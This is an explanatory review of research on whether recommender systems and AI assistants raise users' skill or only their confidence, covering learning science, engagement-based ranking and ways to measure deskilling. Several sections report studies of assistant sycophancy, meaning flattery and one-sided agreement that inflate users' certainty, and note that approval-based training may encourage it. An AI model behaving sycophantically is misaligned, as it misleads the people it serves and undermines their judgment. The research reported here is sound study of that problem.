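# Do recommenders and AI assistants build skill or only confidence? Effects on user competence, overreliance, and how to measure them

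## What separates feeling competent from being competent?

Many people now look for information and explanations through recommender systems and AI assistants, and they can come away with more skill or with only a stronger sense of having it. A recommender system ranks items such as videos, posts or lessons for each user, usually by predicting what that person will click, watch or come back for. Companies call this measured use *engagement*. An AI assistant is a conversational system, built on a large language model, that answers questions and does tasks on request. Someone who wants to bake sourdough might watch a dozen clips recommended on a video site, or ask an assistant why the last loaf came out flat. Psychologists were studying the difference between having a skill and feeling skilled long before either technology existed.

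### One student, three questions

A hypothetical student works through twenty practice problems on conditional probability with an AI assistant open beside her. When she gets stuck, she pastes in the problem, reads the solution, finds that it makes sense and writes it down. She gets eighteen right and expects to score about sixteen out of twenty on the next day's quiz. On the quiz, which has new problems of the same kind, she works without the assistant and gets eight. A field experiment in a Turkish high school produced a similar result.

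Her eighteen measures *assisted performance*, how well a person does a task while the system is available. Her eight measures *unaided performance*, how well the same person does comparable tasks without it. Unaided performance is much closer than assisted performance to what people ordinarily mean by competence. The sixteen she expected reflects her *felt competence*, her own estimate of what she knows or can do. *Calibration* is how closely that estimate matches the actual result.

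Ruzzante, Cevolani and Panizza (2025) measure calibration by subtraction in *Scrolling to wisdom*, a study of news on social media. They ask people how much they know about a topic, from 0 (nothing) to 100 (everything), divide the answer by 100, and subtract the share of ten true-or-false statements they get right. Someone who reports 50 and gets five right scores zero. A score of 1 means total confidence and no correct answers, and −1 means the reverse. By the same arithmetic, the probability student is overconfident by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The measure is a little rough, since a harder set of statements would make everyone look more overconfident even if their confidence stayed the same.

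A person who is 70 per cent sure of every answer and gets 70 per cent right is well calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her choose which answers to check. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones.

People who argue about whether the assistant "helped" this student are often arguing about different things:

1. Did she do better with the system? Eighteen out of twenty does not settle even this until somebody knows what she would have scored on the same set without it. If the answer is eleven, the assistant added seven.
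2. Did she become more able? Here the comparison is between unaided scores. If she would have got six on the quiz a day earlier, then the eight that looked like a failure is a small gain. If a classmate who also started at six worked through the set alone and now gets twelve, the student has learned something and still lost four points against what she could have had.
3. Does she know which of these happened? That depends on the distance between sixteen and eight.

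People's performance with a system, their skill without it, and their opinion of that skill can vary independently. A tourist who reads a Portuguese menu through a translation app understands far more than she would without it. She learns almost no Portuguese, but she knows that, and nothing has gone wrong. With a recommender, the user often has no task to perform while using the system. Someone watching recommended sourdough videos isn't baking, so only her unaided skill and her opinion of it are relevant.

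Several terms for what can go wrong overlap in everyday use. *Cognitive offloading* means using a tool to reduce the mental work a task requires, and it is often harmless, as with a shopping list. *Answer offloading* is the narrower habit of asking an assistant for the complete answer instead of a hint or an explanation. *Overreliance* means accepting a system's output in a single decision when it is wrong or when one's own judgement was better. For example, a cook might remember that 350°F is about 175°C but set the oven to 150°C because the assistant gave that figure.

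*Dependence* is needing the system for tasks one could once do, or could have learned to do, without it. An office worker who cannot write a letter of complaint alone depends on the assistant even if every letter it drafts is excellent, so dependence can occur without overreliance. Dependence can come from *deskilling*, the loss of a skill one already had, as when an experienced programmer hands all debugging to an assistant for two years and then cannot trace a fault by hand. It can also come from *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire a skill because a system did the work during training, as with a trainee programmer who has had the assistant since the first week. The experienced programmer's loss can be measured against earlier performance, but the trainee's gap would show only in a comparison with trainees who learned without the assistant.

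### Performance in practice and lasting learning

A practice score of eighteen can go with a quiz score of eight because a practice score measures performance, which may or may not indicate learning. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review decades of experiments on this distinction. They define learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support long-term retention and transfer to new situations, and performance as the temporary fluctuations that a teacher can observe during practice or immediately afterwards.

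Feeling competent and being competent can each occur without the other. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day and gave one group no food there until day 11. Until then, these rats made as many errors as rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had been fed in the maze from the start. They had been learning the maze for days without showing it in their behaviour.

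In some experiments closer to the case of an assistant, help raised practice scores but lowered later ones. In 1968, Baker had people practise tracking a target with a joystick while another person physically guided some of them through the movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group retained no more than people who had only watched.

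How people practise can produce the same reversal even when nobody helps them. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught people to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. Those who finished all the problems on one solid before starting the next solved more during practice, but those who worked through the problems in mixed order solved more a week later. Roediger and Karpicke (2006) found the same pattern with short texts. Some participants read a passage twice. Others read it once and then tried to recall it without feedback, so they went back over only the 70 per cent or so that they could remember. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but those who had tested themselves remembered more after two days and after a week, contrary to the participants' predictions.

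In 1992, Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed an explanation that distinguishes a memory's *storage strength*, how thoroughly it connects with everything else a person knows, from its *retrieval strength*, how easily it currently comes to mind. Current performance reflects retrieval strength. Their central claim is that the more accessible a memory already is, the less storage strength practice adds. If that holds for worked solutions too, copying a solution from the screen should add much less storage strength than reconstructing it the next morning, when it is half-forgotten.

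This leads to the idea of *desirable difficulties*, such as spacing out study sessions, mixing kinds of problems, testing oneself, and producing an answer before seeing it. These practices slow people down and cause errors, but they tend to improve retention. Even a guess that is almost certain to be wrong can help. In experiments that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people who saw "whale" and had to guess its partner word, "mammal", almost always guessed wrong, but they later remembered the pair better than people who had simply read it.

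A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it, so the theory doesn't support leaving a student stuck for an hour on a problem she has no way to start. A hint that lets her finish the step herself may keep the useful effort, while a full solution probably removes it. Soderstrom and Bjork count telling desirable difficulties from undesirable ones among the field's unsolved problems.

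*The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* applies the framework directly to chatbots. By this argument, when a student asks ChatGPT to summarise a chapter, the program does the generating and synthesising that she needed to practise, and the polished result may also leave her confident. This is theory, and it extrapolates from experiments that mostly used word lists, short passages or arm movements. Baker's guided joystick is perhaps the nearest match, but the guide only moved the learner's hand, whereas an assistant can also explain why a step is right.

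### How people judge what they know

People infer how well they know something from cues. Early researchers assumed that people could more or less inspect their memory directly, but *Self-Regulated Learning* (Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell, 2013) compares the judgment to a speedometer, which derives speed from how fast the wheels turn. The most influential cues are experiences of the moment, such as how familiar the material looks, how quickly an answer comes to mind, and how easy the text is to read. Psychologists call this ease *fluency*.

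Fluency is often a good guide because things people know well tend to come to mind quickly, but other causes of ease produce the same feeling. Kornell and colleagues showed people single words in large or small type and told them which words would appear again for further study. Type size affected what participants predicted they would remember but not what they actually remembered. Extra study greatly improved their memory but barely changed their predictions. Kelley and Lindsay asked general-knowledge questions such as Buffalo Bill's last name. Seeing "Cody" earlier in the session made people more confident in that correct answer, and seeing "Hickok" made them more confident in that wrong one.

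A finished solution supplies many of these cues. Bjork and colleagues describe a *foresight bias*, which arises because people study with the answer in view but are tested without it. An answer that looks obvious next to its question may not come to mind when the question appears alone. Seeing the solution also deprives people of the experience of working it out, which would have corrected their impression. In one experiment, people judged how hard anagrams would be for others. Those who first solved FSCAR themselves judged far more accurately than those who saw it printed beside SCARF. The probability student who nods along to a clear derivation is like the second group.

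Familiarity also distorts people's sense of how well they understand whole subjects. Ruzzante and colleagues connect this to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people rate their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain them.

Experience does not reliably teach people which study methods work. Across several experiments by Kornell, 90 per cent of participants did better after spacing their study than after bunching it. Yet after the sessions, 72 per cent said that bunching had worked better.

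Smooth video has been studied more directly. *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning* (Witherby and Carpenter, 2022) tested students on a 22-minute narrated slide lecture about signal detection theory. Half heard a confident delivery, and half heard the same speaker read the same script with awkward pauses, stumbles and frequent "um"s. In the first experiment, with 112 students, those who heard the confident version rated their learning at 2.67 on a five-point scale, against 2.20 for the others. Their test scores were about six points higher out of a hundred, which could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. A second experiment, with 214 students, gives clearer evidence. The confident version again made students feel they had learned more, but the two groups' test scores were within a point of each other. Blurring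 the slides affected neither felt learning nor test scores, so the feeling of learning seems to depend more on how smoothly the speaker talks than on how sharp the picture is.

In the same data, however, students who heard the fluent lecture did not predict significantly higher percentages for themselves on the coming test. "How well do you feel you have learned this?" and "What will you score?" both measure felt competence, but they produced different results. Researchers who report that a system raises confidence need to specify which question they asked.

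Viewers also don't have to do anything while watching a video. Bjork and colleagues say, for example, that frequent fliers would learn more from putting on and inflating a life vest once than from all the demonstrations they have sat through.

The best-known evidence that students can mistake effort for poor learning comes from Harvard physics courses. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 149 students between two rooms for two classes. Students in one room listened to a polished lecture that worked through the example problems, while those in the other attempted the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the same solutions. The rooms swapped methods for the second class. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a twelve-question test after the active class, but rated their own learning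 0.56 standard deviations lower. In interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette, in *Lessons in learning*, that this kind of effort can be "misinterpreted as a sign of poor learning".

The students took that test at the end of each class, so by Soderstrom and Bjork's definition it measured unaided performance just after instruction, which might not last. The reversal in feeling is not universal. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomised crossover trial, students felt that they had learned more in the interactive sessions. The researchers suspect that people with a degree and a year of medical training judge their own learning better, though they allow that the subject matter may be the reason. Consistent with the first explanation, Deslauriers and colleagues found that the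 more physics their students already knew, the more closely the feeling of learning tracked the test score. If so, beginners, who have the most reason to ask for help, also have the least reliable sense of their own progress.

People can get better cues than these by testing their memory after a delay. Dunlosky and Nelson had participants study pairs of words and predict which ones they would later recall. The correlation between prediction and recall was below 0.6 when participants predicted straight after study or with both words in view, and above 0.9 when they predicted after a delay with only the first word in view. Some of that improvement may be an artefact, because trying to recall a word also strengthens the memory of it. Bjork and colleagues leave the question open. The equivalent for the probability student would be to close the assistant, wait a few hours and try a new problem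 before guessing her score.

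## Why might a system tuned for engagement or approval raise confidence but not skill?

The student's score on that new problem, attempted hours later without the assistant, would show how much she had learned, but the company behind the assistant usually won't see it. Companies tune recommenders and assistants mainly on what people do, or say they like, while using them.

### What goes into a recommender's score

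A recommender combines its predictions of how a user will respond to an item into one score, then ranks items by that score. At Pinterest, a site for browsing and saving images, the ranking model multiplies the predicted probability of each action, such as a save or a click, by a weight and adds up the results (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, 2026).

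That sum has no term for skill. Two videos with the same predicted clicks and watch time get the same score, even if one teaches a great deal and the other teaches nothing. Teaching can affect a video's rank only by changing what people do on the site.

Suppose 80 per cent of viewers finish Video A, a brisk clip about sourdough, and each person who finishes gains 0.1 units of skill. Only 30 per cent finish Exercise B, in which they work out the flour and water for three different loaves, but each person who finishes gains a full unit. If people who stop early gain nothing, A adds an average of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 units per showing and B adds 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. A system that ranks by predicted completion still puts A first, although A produces almost three-quarters less learning per showing than B.

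If B's completion rate fell to 5 per cent, B would add only 0.05 units per showing, and A would teach more. The best argument for engagement is that nobody learns from an exercise they close after ten seconds, and a ranker that ignored completion would fill the feed with useful material that hardly anyone finishes. But the completion ranker shows A whether B's rate is 30 per cent or 5 per cent, even though B teaches more whenever its rate is above 8 per cent. Finding that threshold requires an estimate of what each finisher learns. Some educational recommenders try to estimate this, but completion data do not contain it.

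### Optimising for return visits

Developers can reply that they no longer optimise for the next click. Wang and colleagues warn that optimising for immediate engagement alone could hurt "long-term user value", and their system optimises for retention, meaning whether a user comes back and stays active. Return visits are rare and come late, so the team looked for earlier behaviour that predicts them. They examined what distinguished the few people who became regular Pinterest users after using it on at most one day a week. Saving images and following long chains of related ones predicted this change, but skimming a lot of content did not once the team controlled for how much each person had seen.

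The resulting rewards count saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with a penalty for images that people open and abandon within about a second. In one live test, rewarding downloads and screenshots raised the number of weekly users by 0.1 per cent. These actions are better signs of interest than a stray click, but they are still engagement, so someone who saves a dozen sourdough recipes and never bakes would count as a success.

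User retention could even fall when a system teaches well. A baker who no longer needs a recipe has one less reason to visit, though another might come back for something harder, so we can't tell from visit counts alone which baker learned more.

### When people watch more than they want to

A platform could misread what its users want even if its only aim were to make them happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, assuming that people eat what they want to eat, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host's assumption would probably have been right.

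Kleinberg and colleagues' model splits the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and treats the reflective part's wishes as what the user really wants. After each item, the impulsive part continues automatically to the next with probability *p*, which they call the content's "moreishness". Otherwise, the reflective part decides whether to stay. It gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Each item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing.

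A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item is worth *v* − *W*. Then the reflective part has had enough, but the impulsive part may keep going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives:

- expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

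If the net value would be negative, the reflective part keeps the user off the platform altogether. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

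If sessions lengthened from 10 items to 14, a platform could not tell from that alone whether its users had gained four units of value or lost four. If it kept making the content more moreish, sessions would keep getting longer until the user quit the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. They don't conclude that appealing to impulse is always bad, because when more moreish content is also sufficiently more valuable, engagement and value rise together at first and then diverge.

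The model measures how well off people are, not how skilled they are. Someone who wants an evening of comedy, and on reflection is glad to have had one, counts as well off but learns nothing. A platform could supplement its behavioural data, for instance by asking people whether their time was well spent, but asking whether they had learned something would be less reliable. A ranker tuned to the Harvard physics students' answers would have favoured the polished lecture over the active class that taught them more.

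### Do engagement rankers pick shallow videos?

In the sourdough example, the less instructive item is also the one people finish. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how common that is. The researchers graded about 150,000 short videos for depth. Level 0 is for clips that mainly amuse or move the viewer, level 3 for demonstrations of how to do something, and level 6 for videos that build a principle people could apply elsewhere. A language model did most of the grading from each video's caption, category and transcript, after matching human graders exactly on 78 per cent of a test set. The researchers then ran 13 recommenders on a week of records from 10,000 users and compared each system's top 20 picks with a random selection.

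The recommenders predicted what people would engage with far better than chance. On the full data, their picks recovered between 1.6 and 2.7 per cent of the interactions that the researchers had held back, compared with 0.02 per cent for random picks. But the videos they picked were barely deeper than random ones. On a depth scale where 100 would mean that every video was at level 6, the 13 systems scored between 6.70 and 7.59, and random selection scored 6.59. On a smaller version of the data, four of the 13 scored below random selection.

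Deng and colleagues' numbers suggest that most of the available videos were shallow and that ranking by engagement made almost no difference. This fits the data better than their conclusion that the systems favour shallow videos. The effect is milder than in the sourdough example, where the ranker steers people away from the better lesson. But years of competition for attention among video makers may already have shaped the collection, and a comparison with random picks from the same collection would miss that.

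The depth score also depends on words, so a silent demonstration of how to knead dough may get no grade, and the comparison counts ungraded videos as zero. The score describes what a video offers, but nobody tested the viewers. They might enjoy and follow a level 4 explanation and still be unable to repeat it.

### What an assistant's training rewards

Developers train an assistant's language model on large amounts of text, then refine it using people's judgments. In the standard method, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of replies. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model to predict which replies people will prefer, then adjust the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores more highly.

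A rater might compare two replies to the probability student, one that sets out the whole solution and one that asks what she has tried so far. The comparison takes a minute or two and her quiz is tomorrow, so the rater's choice cannot reflect her score. A company can tell its raters to prefer replies that teach, but the raters then have to guess which replies do.

Raters may also favour *sycophancy*, the tendency of an assistant to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier evidence that agreeable replies can win in preference data even when they are no more truthful. Training on approval could therefore push assistants towards flattery, though this evidence doesn't establish how much of today's flattery comes from that training. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic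 AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) lists such training as one of four possible causes of sycophancy. Another is that a model may treat a user's stated hypothesis as a request for supporting examples.

### Do people prefer assistants that agree with them?

Users prefer a sycophantic assistant to one that takes the other side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic version rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. The "dependence" in the title refers to trust and to this stated intention. The study did not test whether anyone came to need the chatbot.

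*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference. In three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, participants consistently chose agreeable chatbots over ones that challenged their beliefs. A follow-up on personal dilemmas, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), suggests why. Most users picked the sycophantic version because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

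Comparisons with an ordinary assistant give different results. Naveed and Fain gave the same model several sets of instructions, and about 400 people either discussed policy with one version or got its comments on emails they had written. The version told to put accuracy first was far more accurate under pressure from a user. On one test it was right 82 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the model with no special instructions and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic version. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between groups.

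In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that participants judged a more sycophantic chatbot a little less useful than the default and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The default was already fairly agreeable, with 62 per cent of its arguments supporting whatever the user was inclined to do. So people seem to like agreement up to roughly the level assistants already provide.

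Cheng and colleagues claim that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. Conlon and Schwardmann put the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones, but there was no significant trend after 2024. Companies have also sometimes curbed sycophancy, as when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after complaints that it was too sycophantic. The incentive may explain why assistants became agreeable, but so far it has not made them steadily more so.

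### Does agreement make people surer, and are they right to be?

In Cheng and colleagues' study of personal conflicts, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the other version. The sycophantic version had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified, while the other, according to the study's 2025 preprint, had instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The study had no neutral version, so the gap combines any increase in ratings from flattery with any decrease from disapproval.

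Rathje and colleagues come closer to measuring how competent people feel. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their political views and more inclined to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence. Talking politics with a sycophantic chatbot is unlikely to make anyone more intelligent, so the higher self-ratings look like confidence without competence. However, the researchers had made these chatbots sycophantic. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models in the same study had no effect on political attitudes.

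Batista and Griffiths measured confidence and success together, and they began with a mathematical argument that even a perfectly rational person could be misled. Suppose that after a first clue, *d*₀, she gives each possible hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She tells the assistant her current guess, *h*\*, and it replies with an example, *d*₁, chosen from those that *h*\* would produce. She takes the example for a fresh observation of the world and updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the example. If one averages over all the guesses she might have offered and all the examples she might have received, her new probabilities equal her old ones:

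E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Examples drawn from users' own guesses bring them no closer to the truth on average. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit, and so grows surer of whichever hypothesis she happened to name.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people in such experiments guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and between rounds a chatbot supplied a new sequence. With the ordinary GPT-5.1 model, 5.9 per cent found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points on average. When the chatbot instead supplied random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. A random sequence such as 12-4-30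 rules out "goes up by two", while 8-10-12 seems to confirm it. Most people in the random group still missed the rule, so for them the fall in confidence improved calibration. But more people dropped out of that group before the final rating, which makes its average less certain.

Among people using a chatbot told to praise them enthusiastically, 11.8 per cent found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples seems to matter more than the praise. Rathje and colleagues likewise traced the rise in certainty to one-sided facts, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. A feed that mostly shows viewers examples of what they already believe could mislead them in the same way, and a laboratory study of personalisation has examined this possibility.

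The main evidence against a general harm comes from an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of thirty, such as dividing savings between investments or estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once, without a chatbot, or first talked to one for about three minutes. If sycophancy reinforces people's initial leanings, the chat should have widened the gap between people with opposite leanings. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 per cent expected this. The default chatbot instead narrowed the gap by about a fifth. A more sycophantic version left the gap roughly the same as without a chat, so the added flattery cancelled the default chatbot's benefit.

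On tasks with a correct answer, the default chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the confidence people gained was justified. In most of these tasks, the chatbot could offer facts and counterarguments that the person lacked, even if it slanted them. In the number game, it supplied only the next example, which probably explains the different results. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings.

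People made all these decisions within minutes of the conversation, and nobody then had to do a similar task alone. Someone who estimates a tax bill more accurately after asking a chatbot may have learned how tax brackets work, or may only have remembered the figure it gave.

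## How can a test tell felt understanding from real skill?

To tell felt understanding from real skill, a test can have the person work out a second tax bill, with a different income and no chatbot. Remembering the first figure won't help, so the person has to know how the brackets work. In most experiments on assistants and skill, people likewise practise with or without the system, and then everyone works alone on new problems.

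### The standard experiment

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) followed this plan with 704 adults in the UK. Participants practised ten fraction problems online, most of them with an assistant in a chat panel, and then did six new problems alone. The study mainly looked for ways to discourage people from asking for complete answers, but it also compared 137 people who had an ordinary assistant with 146 who had none. The task came from Liu and colleagues, who had found that people did worse alone after using an assistant.

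A full version of the experiment starts with a *pretest*, a set of problems people attempt before practising. Without one, a final score of 5.5 out of ten could be a gain from 4 or a loss from 7. Maier and colleagues gave no pretest, so they could compare their groups but not measure how much anyone had learned.

Researchers then choose at random who gets the assistant. If people chose for themselves, those who found fractions hard might choose it more often and score lower whatever the assistant did. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives a similar example from Simon Newcomb. In 1886 he pointed out that quinine and fever went together because people took quinine where fever was common, so the link was no evidence that quinine caused fever.

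The fraction experiment may contain a similar case. Among people who had an assistant, those who asked for the complete answer on an extra 10 per cent of the practice problems had 32 per cent lower odds of getting a test question right. Copying answers may have kept them from learning. But the experiment only randomized who had the assistant, not what people asked it, so those who asked for the most answers may have been worse at fractions from the start. The researchers adjusted for people's stated confidence, which is a poor substitute for a pretest.

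During practice, both groups should get the same problems, time and feedback, so that only the assistant differs. Giving the controls a textbook and a search engine tests the assistant against what a student would otherwise use, while giving them nothing tests it against no help. Maier and colleagues showed everybody the correct solution after each problem, so even their controls had some help. People with the assistant got 77 per cent of the practice problems right, and the controls got 68 per cent.

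After practising, people predict their scores on a test they will take without the assistant. They need to know before predicting that they won't have it, because someone who expects to keep it may predict nine out of ten and be right about what she would have scored with it. Maier and colleagues told participants about the solo test before practice began. This makes the predictions easier to interpret, but people who expect such a test may practise more carefully than they would at home.

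The experimenter now removes the assistant and sets new problems of the same kind. Someone who practised ⅔ + ¼ might get ⅗ + ⅙. She needs to know how to find a common denominator, because remembering that the first answer was 11/12 won't help her. After each answer, she rates how sure she is of it before learning whether it was right.

A *delayed test*, given days or weeks later, shows whether the skill has lasted. The first test also serves as practice for the delayed one, so a cautious experimenter gives some people only the delayed test. Studies lasting months need other designs as well.

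A *transfer test* uses problems that look different from the practiced ones but depend on the same idea. For example, if a recipe for four people needs ⅔ of a cup of milk, how much does it need for six? Someone who has learned only a routine for rows of printed fractions may not notice that this is a fraction problem.

### Confidence, skill and bias on a ten-question test

Suppose that an experiment like this produces the following averages on a ten-question test:

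| | Predicted score | Actual score | Bias (predicted minus actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised alone | 6.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Practised with the assistant | 7.5 | 5.5 | +2.0 |
| Effect of the assistant | +1.5 | −1.0 | +2.5 |

The assistant raised confidence by a question and a half and lowered skill by one question. *Bias* is the predicted score minus the actual score, so a positive number means overconfidence. The controls were slightly underconfident and the assistant users were clearly overconfident, which makes the effect on bias 2.0 − (−0.5) = 2.5. (Maier and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so in their results a positive number means that people underestimated themselves.)

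A researcher who reported only the 2.5 increase in bias would leave out how much came from higher predictions and how much from lower scores. An assistant could produce the same increase by raising predictions by 2.5 without changing skill, or by lowering scores by 2.5 without changing predictions. A clear warning might fix the first problem, but the second requires a different way of practising.

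Large errors can also cancel out in an average. The controls' bias of −0.5 could mean that everyone underestimated themselves by half a question, or that half of them predicted three too many and the other half four too few. A researcher can tell these cases apart by averaging the size of each person's error and ignoring its direction. That average would be 0.5 in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

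A small study can easily miss a loss of one question in ten. In the fraction experiment, the standard deviation of scores was about a third of the full score. If scores on a ten-question test varied as much, a one-question loss would be about 0.3 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues calculated that they needed 139 people in each of their five groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of that size.

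In the experiment, people who had practised with the ordinary assistant got 62 per cent of the test questions right, against 65 per cent for the controls. The difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 58 per cent lower odds of a right answer with the assistant to 51 per cent higher odds, so the result is compatible with a serious loss, no effect or a substantial gain.

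### Knowing which answers are shaky

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well people can tell their good answers from their bad ones. Bias doesn't measure this, but researchers can calculate it from the confidence ratings people give after each question.

Suppose that a woman answers six questions and rates her confidence in each from 0 to 10. Her three right answers get ratings of 9, 7 and 6, and her three wrong ones get 8, 5 and 4. Each right answer can be paired with each wrong answer, which makes nine pairs, and the calculation counts how often the right answer has the higher rating:

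- The 9 is higher than 8, 5 and 4, so all three of its pairs are in the right order.
- The 7 is higher than 5 and 4 but lower than 8, so two are.
- The 6 is also higher than 5 and 4 but lower than 8, so two more are.

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the score is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half. Someone whose ratings were unrelated to whether she was right would average 0.5, and someone who was always surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones would get 1.

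Statisticians call this number the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. Each point on the curve plots the share of right answers at or above a confidence cutoff against the share of wrong answers at or above it. At a cutoff of 7, for example, the point includes two of this woman's three right answers and one of her three wrong ones. If confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, the curve rises steeply before it moves to the right as the cutoff is lowered, so more area lies beneath it. The area under her curve is again 7/9.

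She is also overconfident. If a rating of 9 means "90 per cent sure", her average confidence is 65 per cent, but she got only 50 per cent right. Her ratings can still help her find mistakes. If she checks the three answers she is least sure of, she will find two of her three mistakes, whereas three answers picked at random would contain 1.5 mistakes on average. Adding a point to each rating would make her more overconfident without changing her AUC, because the order of her ratings would stay the same.

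Sensitivity may matter more than bias for someone using an assistant, because a student who is generally overconfident but knows which steps she doesn't follow can still ask about them.

Short tests measure sensitivity badly. On Maier and colleagues' six-question test, a person with three right answers and three wrong ones has nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so changing the order of one pair moves the score by 0.11. A person with five right and one wrong has only five pairs, so the same change moves the score by 0.20. Anyone who gets all six right or all six wrong has no pairs and drops out of the calculation. If an assistant changes how many people get everything right, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

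A test that mixes very easy and very hard questions will also make people look better at judging their own answers than a test with questions of similar difficulty. Almost anyone can tell that they did better on "What is half of four?" than on a question about dividing three nested fractions. All groups therefore need the same questions, and AUCs from different tests are hard to compare.

### Asking people to explain

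Asking people to predict their score makes sense for fractions, because they know roughly what the test will look like. Predicting a score is harder for a broad subject such as inflation. For these subjects, psychologists often use a method that Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes it step by step.

Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they explained the causes step by step in writing, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

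The drop from the first rating to the second measures the illusion of explanatory depth. A later calculation from two of the original studies put it at 0.49 standard deviations. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. So the drop isn't just the modesty that might follow any difficult question.

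The method shows that people changed how they rate their own understanding, but not that the new rating is accurate. Someone whose rating falls from 5 to 3 may understand zippers at level 3, or she may understand them quite well and feel discouraged by how clumsily she wrote her explanation. To find out, researchers need to have the explanations graded on the same scale.

Part of the fall in ratings may also come from people reinterpreting the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio works. People may first rate their ability to use a thing and realize only when they have to explain it that the researcher meant the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil's training on the scale should have reduced this problem, but a survey that asks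 "How well do you understand this?" without examples does nothing to prevent it.

Self-ratings may also reflect what people think they ought to know. In earlier research, Gaviria and Corredor found that students overestimated their understanding more for historical events that seemed socially desirable to understand. Their 2024 experiment, with 255 students, did not reproduce this effect. In a possibly related result, Fisher and Keil found that graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics such as how wifi works. Graduates who test an assistant in their own field might therefore be overconfident before they use it.

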